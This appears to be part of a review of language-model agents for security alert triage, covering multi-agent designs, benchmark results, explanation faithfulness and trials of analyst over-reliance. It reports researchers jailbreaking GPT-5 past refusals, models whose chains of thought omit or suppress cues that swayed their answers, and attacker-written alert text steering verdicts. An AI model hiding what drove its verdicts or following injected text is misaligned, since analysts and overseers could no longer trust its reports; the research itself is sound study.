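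3. The judge reads the verdict, the challenge and the evidence. It can escalate the alert, close it or ask for another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

The judge may escalate only if there is concrete evidence of an attack. It may close only if there is evidence of a harmless cause, or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing. An empty search does not justify closing on its own. All roles work from an append-only record, so the system can add entries but not overwrite them. The record distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run. An analyst can later see the first verdict, the objection to it and the reason for the final decision.

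In one case, an alert reported a successful login to an email account from an internal address. The investigator found seven such logins in three minutes and judged them malicious because they looked scripted. The challenger pointed out that no logins had failed or come from an external address, and that an email program might be reconnecting. The judge agreed and closed the alert, and the logins were in fact harmless.

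On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA closed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), of which only 12 were harmless, while Direct-Prompt escalated 135. At ten minutes per review, AIDA's extra 95 alerts would take analysts about 16 hours, but they would spend nearly all of that time on alerts about attacks.

Attacks are much rarer in a real SOC. If 10 out of 10,000 alerts a day concern attacks, the same error rates would produce about 127 escalations, nearly ten of them about real attacks. Reading all 127 would take about 21 hours a day. The filter in the first worked example would send analysts 509 alerts to catch about as many attacks. AIDA also costs about 11 cents per alert, or roughly 1,090 dollars a day at that volume.

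### Which part of AIDA helped?

The challenge and the judge did not cause the fall in missed attacks. With GPT-4.1, the judge overturned the investigator 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the investigator had marked for escalation, so it never caught an attack that the investigator had missed. It also never triggered a second round of searches, so the main test did not use that part of the design.

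The researchers also removed one role at a time, on a subset of 54 attack alerts and 246 harmless ones.

| Version | Attack alerts caught | Harmless alerts escalated | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The investigator alone caught as many attacks as the full system while using less than a fifth of the tokens. The differences between versions of the system are small, and only adding a judge to the investigator and challenger brought a statistically significant benefit. For a SOC worried mainly about missed attacks, the investigator's searches and instructions appear to matter most. AIDA ran a search that returned nothing in only ten of its 225 attack investigations, compared with between 97 and 208 for the five earlier methods.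 It also ran more than twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

The investigator's instructions suit this test well. They warn that the suspicious request may be the only evidence in a scanning alert, and that finding no related events does not make the alert harmless. The researchers refined the instructions for AIDA's roles on 170 other alerts from the same four days.

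### How far the results apply

Almost all the attacks in ALERT-BENCH were reconnaissance, in which an attacker looks for weaknesses before breaking in. Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from a search for hidden directories on a web server and 94 from a scan for flaws in WordPress, a program for running websites. Yang and colleagues would count most such alerts as attack attempts, which the Illinois SOC did not need to examine one by one. Only two alerts were about an intruder gaining greater privileges on a machine, and AIDA closed one of them. It also closed all three alerts about scans for network services.

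A much simpler program could have beaten AIDA on this sample by escalating every alert from two rules about web server errors. Those rules raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts (97.8%) and none of the harmless ones. Nobody would have known in advance that the rules were so reliable, and in another organisation they might not be. But because they separated attacks from harmless alerts so well here, the test is weak evidence of how agents handle rules that fire on both attacks and ordinary work, which is where a SOC most needs an investigation.

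AIDA was also run on a second recording, which included password cracking and data theft. Of 337 alerts, 20 came from attacks. AIDA caught 19 of those and escalated two harmless alerts. For the attack alert it missed, the investigator searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once during a large scan. The search returned only the original alert, and all three roles accepted that as sufficient. A separate challenger can therefore miss the same attack as the investigator if both rely on the same poor search.

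GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and much stronger models are now available, so the 40.4% is not an estimate for current agents. AIDA's results varied greatly with the model. In the smaller test, Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that a SOC can run on its own hardware, matched GPT-4.1 by catching 50 of 54 attack alerts with one false positive. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 but also escalated 31 harmless alerts. GPT-OSS 120B caught only 33, although it is much larger than Qwen3.5 9B. Llama 3.1 8B caught only five, so AIDA's careful procedure did not make up for a weak model.

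*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on SIABench, a set of investigations. The newest models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did much better than older ones, especially on complex tasks, but the best model answered every question correctly in only 8 of 25 investigations. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 87% of questions in easy investigations of computer memory and 33% in hard ones.

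Those 25 cases all contained a real attack, so they test how well an agent reconstructs an attack, not how it decides whether to close an alert. SIABench tests that decision with a separate set of 135 alerts, 55 real and 80 false. It gives the agent a short recording of network traffic with each alert, whereas in ALERT-BENCH the agent has to work out where to look.

In the tests, GPT-5 also stopped on some cases with policy-violation errors, and the researchers had to use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, to complete them. If an agent refuses to examine malicious material, the SOC needs to make sure the alert goes to a person.

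### When to stop searching

In ALERT-BENCH, agents often stopped before they had enough evidence. Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, found that some models instead kept searching after they had enough. Liu and Wang tested older models that an organisation can run on its own hardware. Their simulated alerts had eight possible causes, including three types of attack, an authorised scan and an administration page left open to the internet. The agent could choose among ten searches with different costs.

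Llama 3.1 8B never reached a verdict. All 3,389 of its decisions were requests for another search, even when the prompt stated that no searches were left. Two larger models reached verdicts, but Qwen2.5 32B labeled 25% of the incidents that required action as benign, and Qwen2.5 72B labeled 37% of them as benign.

HESP gives both decisions, what to search for and when to stop, to an ordinary program. The program keeps a list of possible causes with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities after every search. To choose the next search, it calculates how much uncertainty each one would remove on average:

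expected gain = *H*(now) − Σ *P*(*o*) × *H*(after *o*).

*H* is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the sum covers every possible result *o* of the search. The program divides each search's gain by its cost and runs the search with the highest ratio. It stops when one cause has a probability of at least 80% and a current observation supports that cause.

In one example, nine causes (the eight plus "other") each began with a probability of 11%. Two searches left three likely causes at about 33% each. The program then checked the settings of the administration page, found that it was open to anyone, and raised the probability of that cause to 97%. Meanwhile, Llama 3.1 8B proposed the same search of the login records three times.

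The two larger Qwen models' rates of missed incidents fell to 4% and 2% when they were shown the list of causes and probabilities but still chose their own searches. When the program chose the searches and could also stop the investigation, Llama 3.1 8B went from completing no cases to completing 92% with a correct and supported verdict. The program completed the same 92% without a language model. The simulated searches gave nearly the same results every time, so the cases were easy for a program with the expected results built in.

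To use this method, a real SOC would have to know how often each search gives each result for each cause. Liu and Wang obtained these frequencies by running every search on simulated cases with known causes. When the language models estimated them instead, completion fell to between 7% and 38%. The method also requires the true cause to be on the list, which is hardest to ensure for a new kind of attack.

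CORTEX, a system developed by Wei and colleagues, has a different rule for missing evidence. It labels an alert "undetermined" when there is not enough evidence, and counts that label as needing no action, so an attack that leaves little evidence can end up among the harmless alerts. One agent assigns the alert to one or more of seven procedures, such as those for unusual logins or new user accounts. Other agents run the searches for each procedure, and a final agent combines the results. CORTEX escalates the alert if any procedure finds grounds to do so.

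On alerts from real SOCs, CORTEX had an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools, but it took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45. Four of the seven researchers work for Fluency Security, a security company. Wei and colleagues also report that the "false-positive rate" fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but they calculate it from alerts that the system judged to need no action. Taken literally, that would make it a rate of wrong closures. The paper gives no separate figure for missed attacks, so it is unclear how many alerts about real attacks CORTEX closes.

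### Trusting a reassuring result

A search can also make an attack look harmless. A list of scheduled jobs may still include a script the organisation has retired, or a database of known threats may have no entry for a new attacker's address. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied how models treat false information in a related task, where they look for security flaws in computer code. They gave code with notes from an analysis tool to 11 model configurations, including several models from 2026. Some notes falsely stated that the code contained a necessary safety check, and others falsely stated that a check was missing.

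The false assurances did more harm than the false alarms. They lowered the share of flawed code that models detected by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations, with the largest drops in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy on fixed code. Models tended to look for a check and find it when a note said it was missing, but often moved on when a note said it was present. One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

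When the researchers asked that model to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Adding a checking step before the main review and showing the model which claims had failed raised its detection of flawed code that came with false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by only 6 points, which could be chance. Rewording the notes as claims to verify at first produced a gain of 18 points, but the gain fell to 8 points on new code and was no longer significant.

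A model can check a claim about code by reading the lines in front of it. Security alerts may be different, because an agent that reads an outdated list of scheduled jobs has to search elsewhere to discover the mistake. Agents also sometimes call an alert malicious despite reassuring evidence. In four of the seven conflicts at the university, the agent did so because the traffic matched a known attack pattern, even though the threat databases had nothing against the outside address and the firewall had already blocked the traffic. The analysts closed those alerts.

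## Do a system's explanations state its real reasons?

In Liu and Gao's experiment, false notes changed some of the models' verdicts. An analyst could learn this from a model's written reason only if it mentioned the note. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what determined the verdict. Plausibility is how much sense the explanation makes to the reader. An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or plausible without being faithful.

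Suppose a model flags the alert about web-01 only because nginx started a shell and the shell read the password file. An explanation that gives the hour, 02:14, as the reason sounds plausible because intruders often work at night, but it is unfaithful because the model ignored the hour. A faithful explanation can also look wrong. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) examined a detector for malicious PDF files. Explanations of the detector's decisions included the number of US letter-sized boxes, which has little to do with security and probably reflected an accident in the training data. An analyst who dismissed that explanation would have overlooked a real fault in the detector.

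### Removing, repeating and planting

Researchers can't read the reasons for a verdict directly from a large neural network, so they test explanations indirectly. In a removal test, they delete the features that the explanation ranks highest and run the model again. If those features mattered, the score should fall quickly.

The model in the earlier example gave the alert 90 points for the shell and the file read together, 40 for the shell alone, 20 for the file read alone and 10 for neither. It raised an alert at 60. Now suppose there is a third feature, the hour, which the model ignores. Explanation A ranks the shell first, then the file read, then the hour. Explanation B ranks the hour first, then the shell, then the file read.

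| Features removed | Score when following A | Score when following B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| The top one | 20 | 90 |
| The top two | 10 | 20 |
| All three | 10 | 10 |
| Average after removal | 13.3 | 40 |

Suppose two explanations of the same alert, A and B, each name a different feature as the most important. If removing A's feature cancels the alert and removing B's changes nothing, A is more faithful to the system's actual reasons. Dhanuka and Rastogi ran this kind of test by deleting links from an attack graph.

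Removal tests can mislead when features duplicate each other. If either of two features is enough to raise an alert, removing one leaves the score unchanged even though the model used both. Removal can also create an impossible case, such as a file read by a shell that no process started. The model's score for that case may reveal little about the real one.

Another test is to explain the same verdict twice and compare the results. If two top-ten lists share only four features, their overlap is 0.4, and an analyst cannot rely on either list. High overlap is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the explanations give the real reasons, since a method that always listed the time of day as the top feature could be perfectly consistent even if the time had no effect on the verdict.

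To test whether a model's written explanations state its real reasons, researchers often ask it a question twice, the second time adding something that should not affect the answer, such as a suggestion that C is correct. If the model switches to C, the researchers know that the suggestion was one cause of its answer and can check whether the explanation mentions it. An explanation that does may still leave out other causes.

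### Feature attributions that disagree

Warnecke and colleagues tested six attribution methods on four neural-network detectors: two for Android malware, one for malicious PDFs and one for flaws in source code. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA treat the network as a black box, changing the input at random and observing the output. Gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use the network's internal parameters. The table shows averages over the four detectors.

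| Method | Uses the network's internals | Removal test (lower is better) | Overlap between runs (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | No | 0.582 | 0.353 |
| LEMNA | No | 0.702 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | No | 0.823 | 0.279 |
| Gradients | Yes | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.431 | 1.000 |
| LRP | Yes | 0.454 | 1.000 |

The black-box methods repeated fewer than half of their top features from one run to the next because each run used new random changes. On an Android detector that reads whole programs, SHAP's overlap was 0.007. The other methods' perfect scores mean only that their calculations have no random step.

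The black-box methods had particular trouble explaining why an app was classified as harmless. They change an app's features at random and need some of those changes to flip the verdict. Removing a suspicious feature can make malware look harmless, but removing a feature from a harmless app seldom makes it look malicious. In one Android collection, at least 5% of the changes flipped the verdict for only 31% of the harmless apps. For most of the others, the analyst would get an empty or meaningless explanation. A triage system that closes an alert is classifying it as harmless, so these methods may fail on the decisions that most need review.

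Later work found that explanation methods could even disagree about whether an event counted for or against a verdict. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, used several methods to explain one anomaly in a sequence of ten log events. Three methods ranked the first event, in which a server received a block of data, as the strongest sign of an anomaly, while others treated it as evidence against one. A security expert with more than ten years' experience said the event should not have been chosen at all.

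The methods can disagree even when every calculation is correct, because they measure different things. A gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in a feature, while occlusion measures how it responds when the feature is replaced entirely. But an analyst who sees a single list of "reasons" cannot tell that another method would have reversed it.

An expert's judgement cannot show which method is faithful, either. Bhusal and colleagues showed a malware expert the features that several methods had ranked highest for malicious PDFs. The expert would use only the methods that ranked the average position of images first. Those methods may well have been faithful, but the expert chose them because their explanations seemed plausible. Bhusal and colleagues also cite research in which some methods gave much the same explanation after researchers replaced a trained network's parameters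 with random numbers, so those explanations cannot reflect what the network learned.

### Written reasons that omit a cause

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, in text called a chain of thought. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that this text can omit what influenced the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin's team added cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed authority, and that these cues influenced models that never mentioned them. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

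Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, give more faithful explanations than other models but are still far from perfect, according to the research summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how often models acknowledged cues that had influenced them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

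Young repeated that test on 12 reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on the cue.

| What the planted cue claimed | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
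| A professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| An automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The lowest figure may matter for triage agents that can look up how they handled earlier alerts, because an earlier verdict could influence the new one without appearing in the written explanation.

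These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, almost twice the earlier one, probably in part because Young used more explicit cues and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate for Qwen3.5 27B was 68% with one automated judge and 99% with a different procedure.

Young also searched for keywords that referred to the cue and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS 120B's chains of thought mentioned the cue 93% of the time, while its answers never did. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but an answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include it. Either way, a closing note can omit an influence that the full reasoning contains, so a SOC should keep both.

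A triage agent reads most of its evidence through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same text about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to say it had tailored the answer if the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Models were also less likely to disclose the tailoring when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when they read a summary.

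Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between messages and tools by at most 7 points. Asking them to name their sources narrowed the gap in seven models, but Qwen 3.5's gap narrowed mostly because the model became less open about information in the user's message.

This experiment is the closest of these to alert triage, but its cues were preferences, not security evidence, and the researchers supplied the tool call themselves. They included only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the cue. Some answers may still have matched the preference by chance, and in those cases there was no influence to disclose.

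### Testing causes that nobody planted

A planted cue is easy to test because the researcher already knows the cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for naturally arising causes of behaviour. For example, the model Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that returns a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said the function would return a value from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names were a cause.

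Karvonen and colleagues ran many such experiments, then asked other models to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading the model's internal activity did not improve these predictions over reading the transcript alone. The researchers also cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints, but by only 2 points on more general questions. A good score on tests with planted hints is therefore weak evidence that a model's everyday explanations are faithful.

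### A consistent explanation of a wrong verdict

An explanation can be faithful to a system's real reasons even when the verdict is wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) gave three small language models 20 phishing emails and 20 legitimate ones. They used Shapley values to estimate how much each word of an email contributed to the verdict and to the written explanation, then compared the two patterns. A score of 1 means that the words had the same relative influence on both.

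| Model | Alignment on phishing emails | Phishing emails caught | Legitimate emails recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Wizard 7B | 0.12 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The Llama models' explanations matched their verdicts closely, but the models missed most of the phishing emails. Wizard caught twice as many as Llama 2, though its explanations drew on different words from its verdicts. The sample is tiny, the models are old, and matching word patterns are only indirect evidence of faithfulness. But the result fits a larger comparison in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers, although less faithful answers tended to come with more uncertainty. A SOC therefore cannot find wrongly closed alerts just by looking for unfaithful explanations.

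### When the attacker writes part of the evidence

Unlike a medical scan, a security alert may contain text written by an attacker, such as an email, a web request or a file name. A language model reads this text along with its instructions, so an attacker can use it to influence both the verdict and the stated reason.

A faithful explanation would be especially valuable here because it would include the attacker's text among the reasons for closing the alert. An explanation that left it out and cited only ordinary evidence would give the analyst no reason to check that text. Gema and colleagues' results are worrying because attackers' text usually reaches an agent through its tools, where models disclosed less. But they did not test hostile text, so their percentages do not show how often an agent would fail to mention it.

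Feature attribution has a similar weakness. Warnecke and colleagues describe attacks that change a verdict while keeping the explanation almost the same, and others that change the explanation but not the verdict. They conclude that the methods they tested are not robust. They also note that attackers would need access to parts of the system, and that similar changes to program code would probably break the program, so the practical danger is hard to estimate. Generating the explanation again would not expose such manipulation, because the altered input stays the same.

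### Explanations that an analyst can check

Analysts may not need to know how a model reached its verdict if they can check the claims in its explanation. For example, if an explanation claims that nobody logged in to web-02 after 02:14, the analyst can open the login records. Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on how the model produced it. Johnson and colleagues argue that an explanation is most trustworthy when readers can check it against something outside the model.

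SAFE is a tool that explains security flaws that a separate, rule-based program has found in source code. Its language model must look up the rule and read the relevant code before writing an explanation. SAFE keeps the program's original message, links each step of the explanation to a line of code and records which files the model opened. In interviews after an experiment with 24 people, participants said these links helped them find and understand a problem. They based their trust in the verdict on their own reading of the code.

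AIDA applies the same principle to alerts by requiring cited evidence, which the challenger then checks. This should catch errors such as the university agent's report of malware that its own search had not found. The researchers have not tested how analysts use AIDA's record.

Links cannot reveal evidence that the agent never looked for. An analyst could open a record for each claim in the rationale for web-02 and confirm it, but still not learn that the organisation had retired the maintenance script, because the agent never checked. Similarly, in AIDA's second test, all three roles accepted a search that was too narrow to reveal the attack.

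A SOC can expose some omissions by requiring answers to fixed questions for each type of alert, such as "Does this scheduled job still run?" A missing answer would appear as a blank. This works only for questions someone thought of in advance, so it helps least with new kinds of attack.

An agent can also cite evidence selectively. If it retrieves 40 records and cites three reassuring ones, all three citations will be accurate. To judge whether the selection was fair, the analyst would need to read the other 37, which would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

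Even accurate records may not settle whether an alert is an attack. For three of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* found harmless activity with an otherwise identical log line. AIDA closed all three attack alerts. A record can also be false. If an intruder has given a program the name of a backup tool, for instance, the link to the record shows only that the agent copied the name correctly.

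Checking the facts of one case does not show how the system will handle the next. Suppose the agent closed the web-02 alert because of the engineer's old instruction, but gave the lack of outbound connections as its reason. An analyst who confirmed that there were no outbound connections would expect the agent to escalate a similar alert that had them, but the agent might close that one too.

To find out whether the instruction caused the agent to close the alert, the SOC could delete the instruction and run the alert again, much as Karvonen and colleagues renamed the inputs. If the agent closed the alert in 28 of 30 runs with the instruction and 3 of 30 without it, the instruction was the main cause. Each of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations included 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about one to two dollars. At that price, a SOC could test a sample of its closed alerts, but testing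 10,000 alerts a day would cost at least 10,000 dollars a day.

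## Do explanations help analysts catch the system's mistakes?

Running an alert again with one input removed can show whether an explanation is faithful, but not what an analyst will do after reading it. To find that out, researchers have to give people some wrong verdicts and count how many they notice.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a system judges 90 of 100 alerts correctly, and analysts working alone judge 80 correctly. The analysts then see the system's verdicts with explanations and accept every one. Their accuracy rises to 90%, even though they catch none of the system's ten mistakes. Working alone, they might have judged eight of those ten alerts correctly.

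A useful experiment reports separately what people do when the system is wrong. It separates wrong "benign" verdicts from wrong "malicious" ones, because a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm. It also includes a group that judges the same cases without the system's advice, because people would misjudge some cases anyway. To isolate the effect of an explanation, it compares people who see the explanation with people who see only the verdict. Security researchers have rarely done all of this.

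### Measuring reliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. Asking people how much they trust a system is not enough to measure it, because someone who distrusts a system may still follow it to save time.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance through people's decisions. In 20 of them, participants first decided on their own and then decided again after seeing the system's advice. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

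relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers corrected after correct advice) / (all wrong first answers that met correct advice)

relative self-reliance = (correct first answers kept despite wrong advice) / (all correct first answers that met wrong advice)

Suppose an analyst is wrong at first on 20 alerts that the system judges correctly, and switches to the system's answer on 15 of them. The analyst's relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75. On ten other alerts the analyst is right at first and the system is wrong, and the analyst keeps the right answer on four, so relative self-reliance is 0.40. An analyst who accepted all advice would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and one who ignored it all would score the reverse. A helpful explanation should raise one rate without lowering the other.

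Studies also differ in how they define over-reliance. In the example, the analyst gave up a correct answer in six of the ten cases where the system was wrong, a rate of 60%. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides those six cases by all 30 disagreements, which gives a rate of 20%.

Both rates leave out cases in which the person and the system make the same mistake. In triage, these include attacks that both classify as harmless. A good explanation could be especially useful here, for instance by showing that the agent never checked the firewall log. An experiment with a separate group that gets no advice can include such cases.

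Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so trials with security analysts are particularly valuable.

### Microsoft's trial with 167 analysts

The most informative trial of this kind in alert triage comes from Microsoft. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent that classifies emails employees have reported as suspicious as either malicious or benign and writes a short reason for each verdict. In the trial, 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 emails.

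The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent judged all 93 correctly, so Bono introduced mistakes to study. He gave ten malicious emails a false "benign" verdict and a reason that fitted a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the reason the agent had given for a harmless Microsoft 365 email. He gave five harmless emails a false "malicious" verdict in a similar way.

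Each analyst received five malicious emails and 20 harmless ones. The system had wrongly labeled one of the malicious emails "benign" and one of the harmless emails "malicious". Analysts were randomly assigned to one of three groups.

| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | Information about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | None |
| Aware | 56 | "Malicious" verdicts first | Verdict, reason and typical accuracy |
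| Blind | 59 | "Malicious" verdicts first | None |

Analysts in the Aware group read in their instructions that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "benign" verdicts were correct. These rates matched the agent's accuracy on the emails they received. The next table shows how often analysts in the Aware and control groups made mistakes.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Mistakes, Aware group | Mistakes, control group |
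|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (correct) | 12% | 18% |
| Attack | Benign (wrong) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Benign (correct) | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |

When the agent wrongly called an attack benign, 46% of the analysts who had access to its verdict and reason (about 26 of 56) missed the attack, compared with 17% of those without the agent (about 9 of 52). Analysts without the agent missed about the same share of the other attacks, so the ones the agent got wrong were not unusually hard to recognise.

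When the system wrongly labeled an email malicious, the Aware group's error rate did not differ significantly from the control group's. But each analyst saw only one such email, so the estimate is imprecise. The Aware group's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 percentage points lower than the control group's to 25 points higher.

The agent's "benign" verdicts also prevented many false alarms, cutting the share of harmless emails that analysts called malicious from 35% to 14%. Analysts who saw a "benign" verdict therefore became less likely to call an email malicious whether or not the verdict was right. A standard measure of how well people tell two kinds of case apart is

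*d*′ = *z*(share of attacks called malicious) − *z*(share of harmless emails called malicious),

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. For emails that the agent called benign, *d*′ was about 1.2 in the Aware group and 1.3 in the control group. These values are rough because they come from group averages. They suggest that the agent's advice mainly changed how readily analysts suspected an email, and did not make them better at recognising attacks.

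### Should analysts skip the "benign" emails?

Microsoft's product already closes the emails it labels benign, so analysts read only the others. To estimate the effect of this policy, Bono combined the analysts' answers on the emails the agent labeled malicious with the agent's verdicts on the rest. On the original 93 emails, all of which the agent judged correctly, analysts would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. They would find 3.1 times as many if 20% of emails were malicious, the agent caught 80% of attacks, and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were correct. In both scenarios, about 83% of the gain came from reading fewer emails and 17% from the verdicts and reasons.

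Accuracy also improved: the F1 score was 0.53 in the control group, 0.93 under the policy with a perfect agent, and 0.77 with an agent that caught 80% of attacks. With the less accurate agent, the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The share of attacks caught was 70%, against 79% in the control group, but this difference was not significant after Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience.

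The control group caught 83% of the same attacks without the agent's advice, so analysts can evidently find many of the agent's mistakes. They found fewer when they had its advice. Bono concludes that analysts should not review "benign" verdicts at all, because they mostly agree with the agent and the reading takes time. But the trial supports hiding the agent's verdict during the review at least as well as it supports dropping the review.

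The error rates let us compare the options. The table assumes that the agent catches 80 of 100 attacks, which Bono says is close to what Microsoft measured on large samples.

| What analysts do | Attacks caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Read only the emails the agent called malicious | 70 |
| Read all emails with the agent's verdicts | 81 |
| Read all emails without the agent | 82 |
| Read "malicious" emails with the verdict and the others without it | 87 |

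Nobody has tested the last option, which combines results from two groups. It would also produce more false alarms, because analysts without the agent called about a third of harmless emails malicious. The paper's accuracy table lists 79%, not 82%, for those analysts.

The strongest argument for skipping these emails is the time it takes to read them. The control group spent an average of 2.4 minutes on a harmless email. (The paper's table gives the unit as seconds, but analysts could hardly have judged 25 emails in under a minute.) Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 118 are malicious, as in the original sample. An agent performing at the less accurate level would call about 882 benign, including 24 attacks. Reading those 882 without the agent's verdict would take about 35 hours and uncover about 20 of the 24 attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful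 phishing email does. An organisation could also review only a sample of the emails the agent calls benign.

### What the trial leaves open

The Aware group received both the verdict and the reason, and no group saw the verdict alone, so the 46% measures their combined effect. The explanations may have misled analysts, or they may have prevented even more misses. The verdict appeared on the main screen, but the reason was in a separate text file, and Bono does not report how many analysts opened that file.

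The false reasons also fitted the emails well because Bono removed obvious contradictions. Analysts might catch more of a real agent's mistakes if those mistakes leave clues, as when the university's agent reported malware that its own search had not found. But a real agent would write its reason for the email being judged, which could make the reason more convincing than one borrowed from another email.

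The order of the emails also differed between the Aware and control groups. In the Aware group, the attack with the wrong "benign" verdict always came after the five emails the agent had called malicious, when analysts may have been tired or stopped expecting attacks. In the control group, it could come anywhere. Comparing results with the Blind group, which saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without verdicts, could separate the effect of order from that of advice. But the paper and its appendices don't report how many of these attacks the Blind group missed.

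Bono works for the company that sells the agent, and each analyst saw only one email testing each kind of mistake. Even so, the random assignment and the size of the difference make the study strong evidence that wrong "benign" advice can make professionals miss attacks they would otherwise recognise, though it is weak evidence about explanations.

### Explanations that analysts rarely opened

In everyday work, analysts may never look at an explanation. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in which researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States added an explanation tool to software that a team of eleven analysts already used. A classifier labelled documents as malicious, benign or uncertain, and the tool used SHAP values to rank the features that had most influenced the label.

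The researchers collected data for 36 days before the tool arrived and 43 days afterwards. Of 2,834 alerts, analysts promoted 17 for further investigation. They opened an explanation for two of the nine alerts they promoted before the tool arrived, when an older explanation display was available, and for two of the eight they promoted afterwards.

The tool was not in the program where analysts recorded their decisions. Some analysts had missed the training, and all had other evidence that was easier to use, including the file itself. Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that working out why one of many detectors had raised an alert was not an efficient way to triage it. The people who maintained the classifier were more interested because they had to find and correct its errors.

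The paper's abstract says the tool did not make analysts' decisions more accurate, but the logs record only whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not who was right. Analysts agreed with it in 15 of the 16 promoted cases that had a definite label. In the other case, an analyst rejected a "benign" label without opening the explanation. Only one analyst completed the survey on trust. The pilot suggests that analysts made little use of the explanations, but it can't establish whether the explanations helped anyone catch mistakes.

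### Better fixes, but no clear gain in triage

Johnson and colleagues tested explanations of possible flaws in computer code. Their 24 participants used an older and a newer version of SAFE, in varying order, to decide whether a scanner's warnings pointed to real flaws and how to fix them. The newer version's explanations were shorter, better organised and linked to the code. Both versions explained the warnings, so the experiment could not show whether having an explanation was better than having none.

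| Result | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings judged correctly | 46% | 53% |
| Proposed fixes that were correct | 19% | 41% |
| Usability score out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 |

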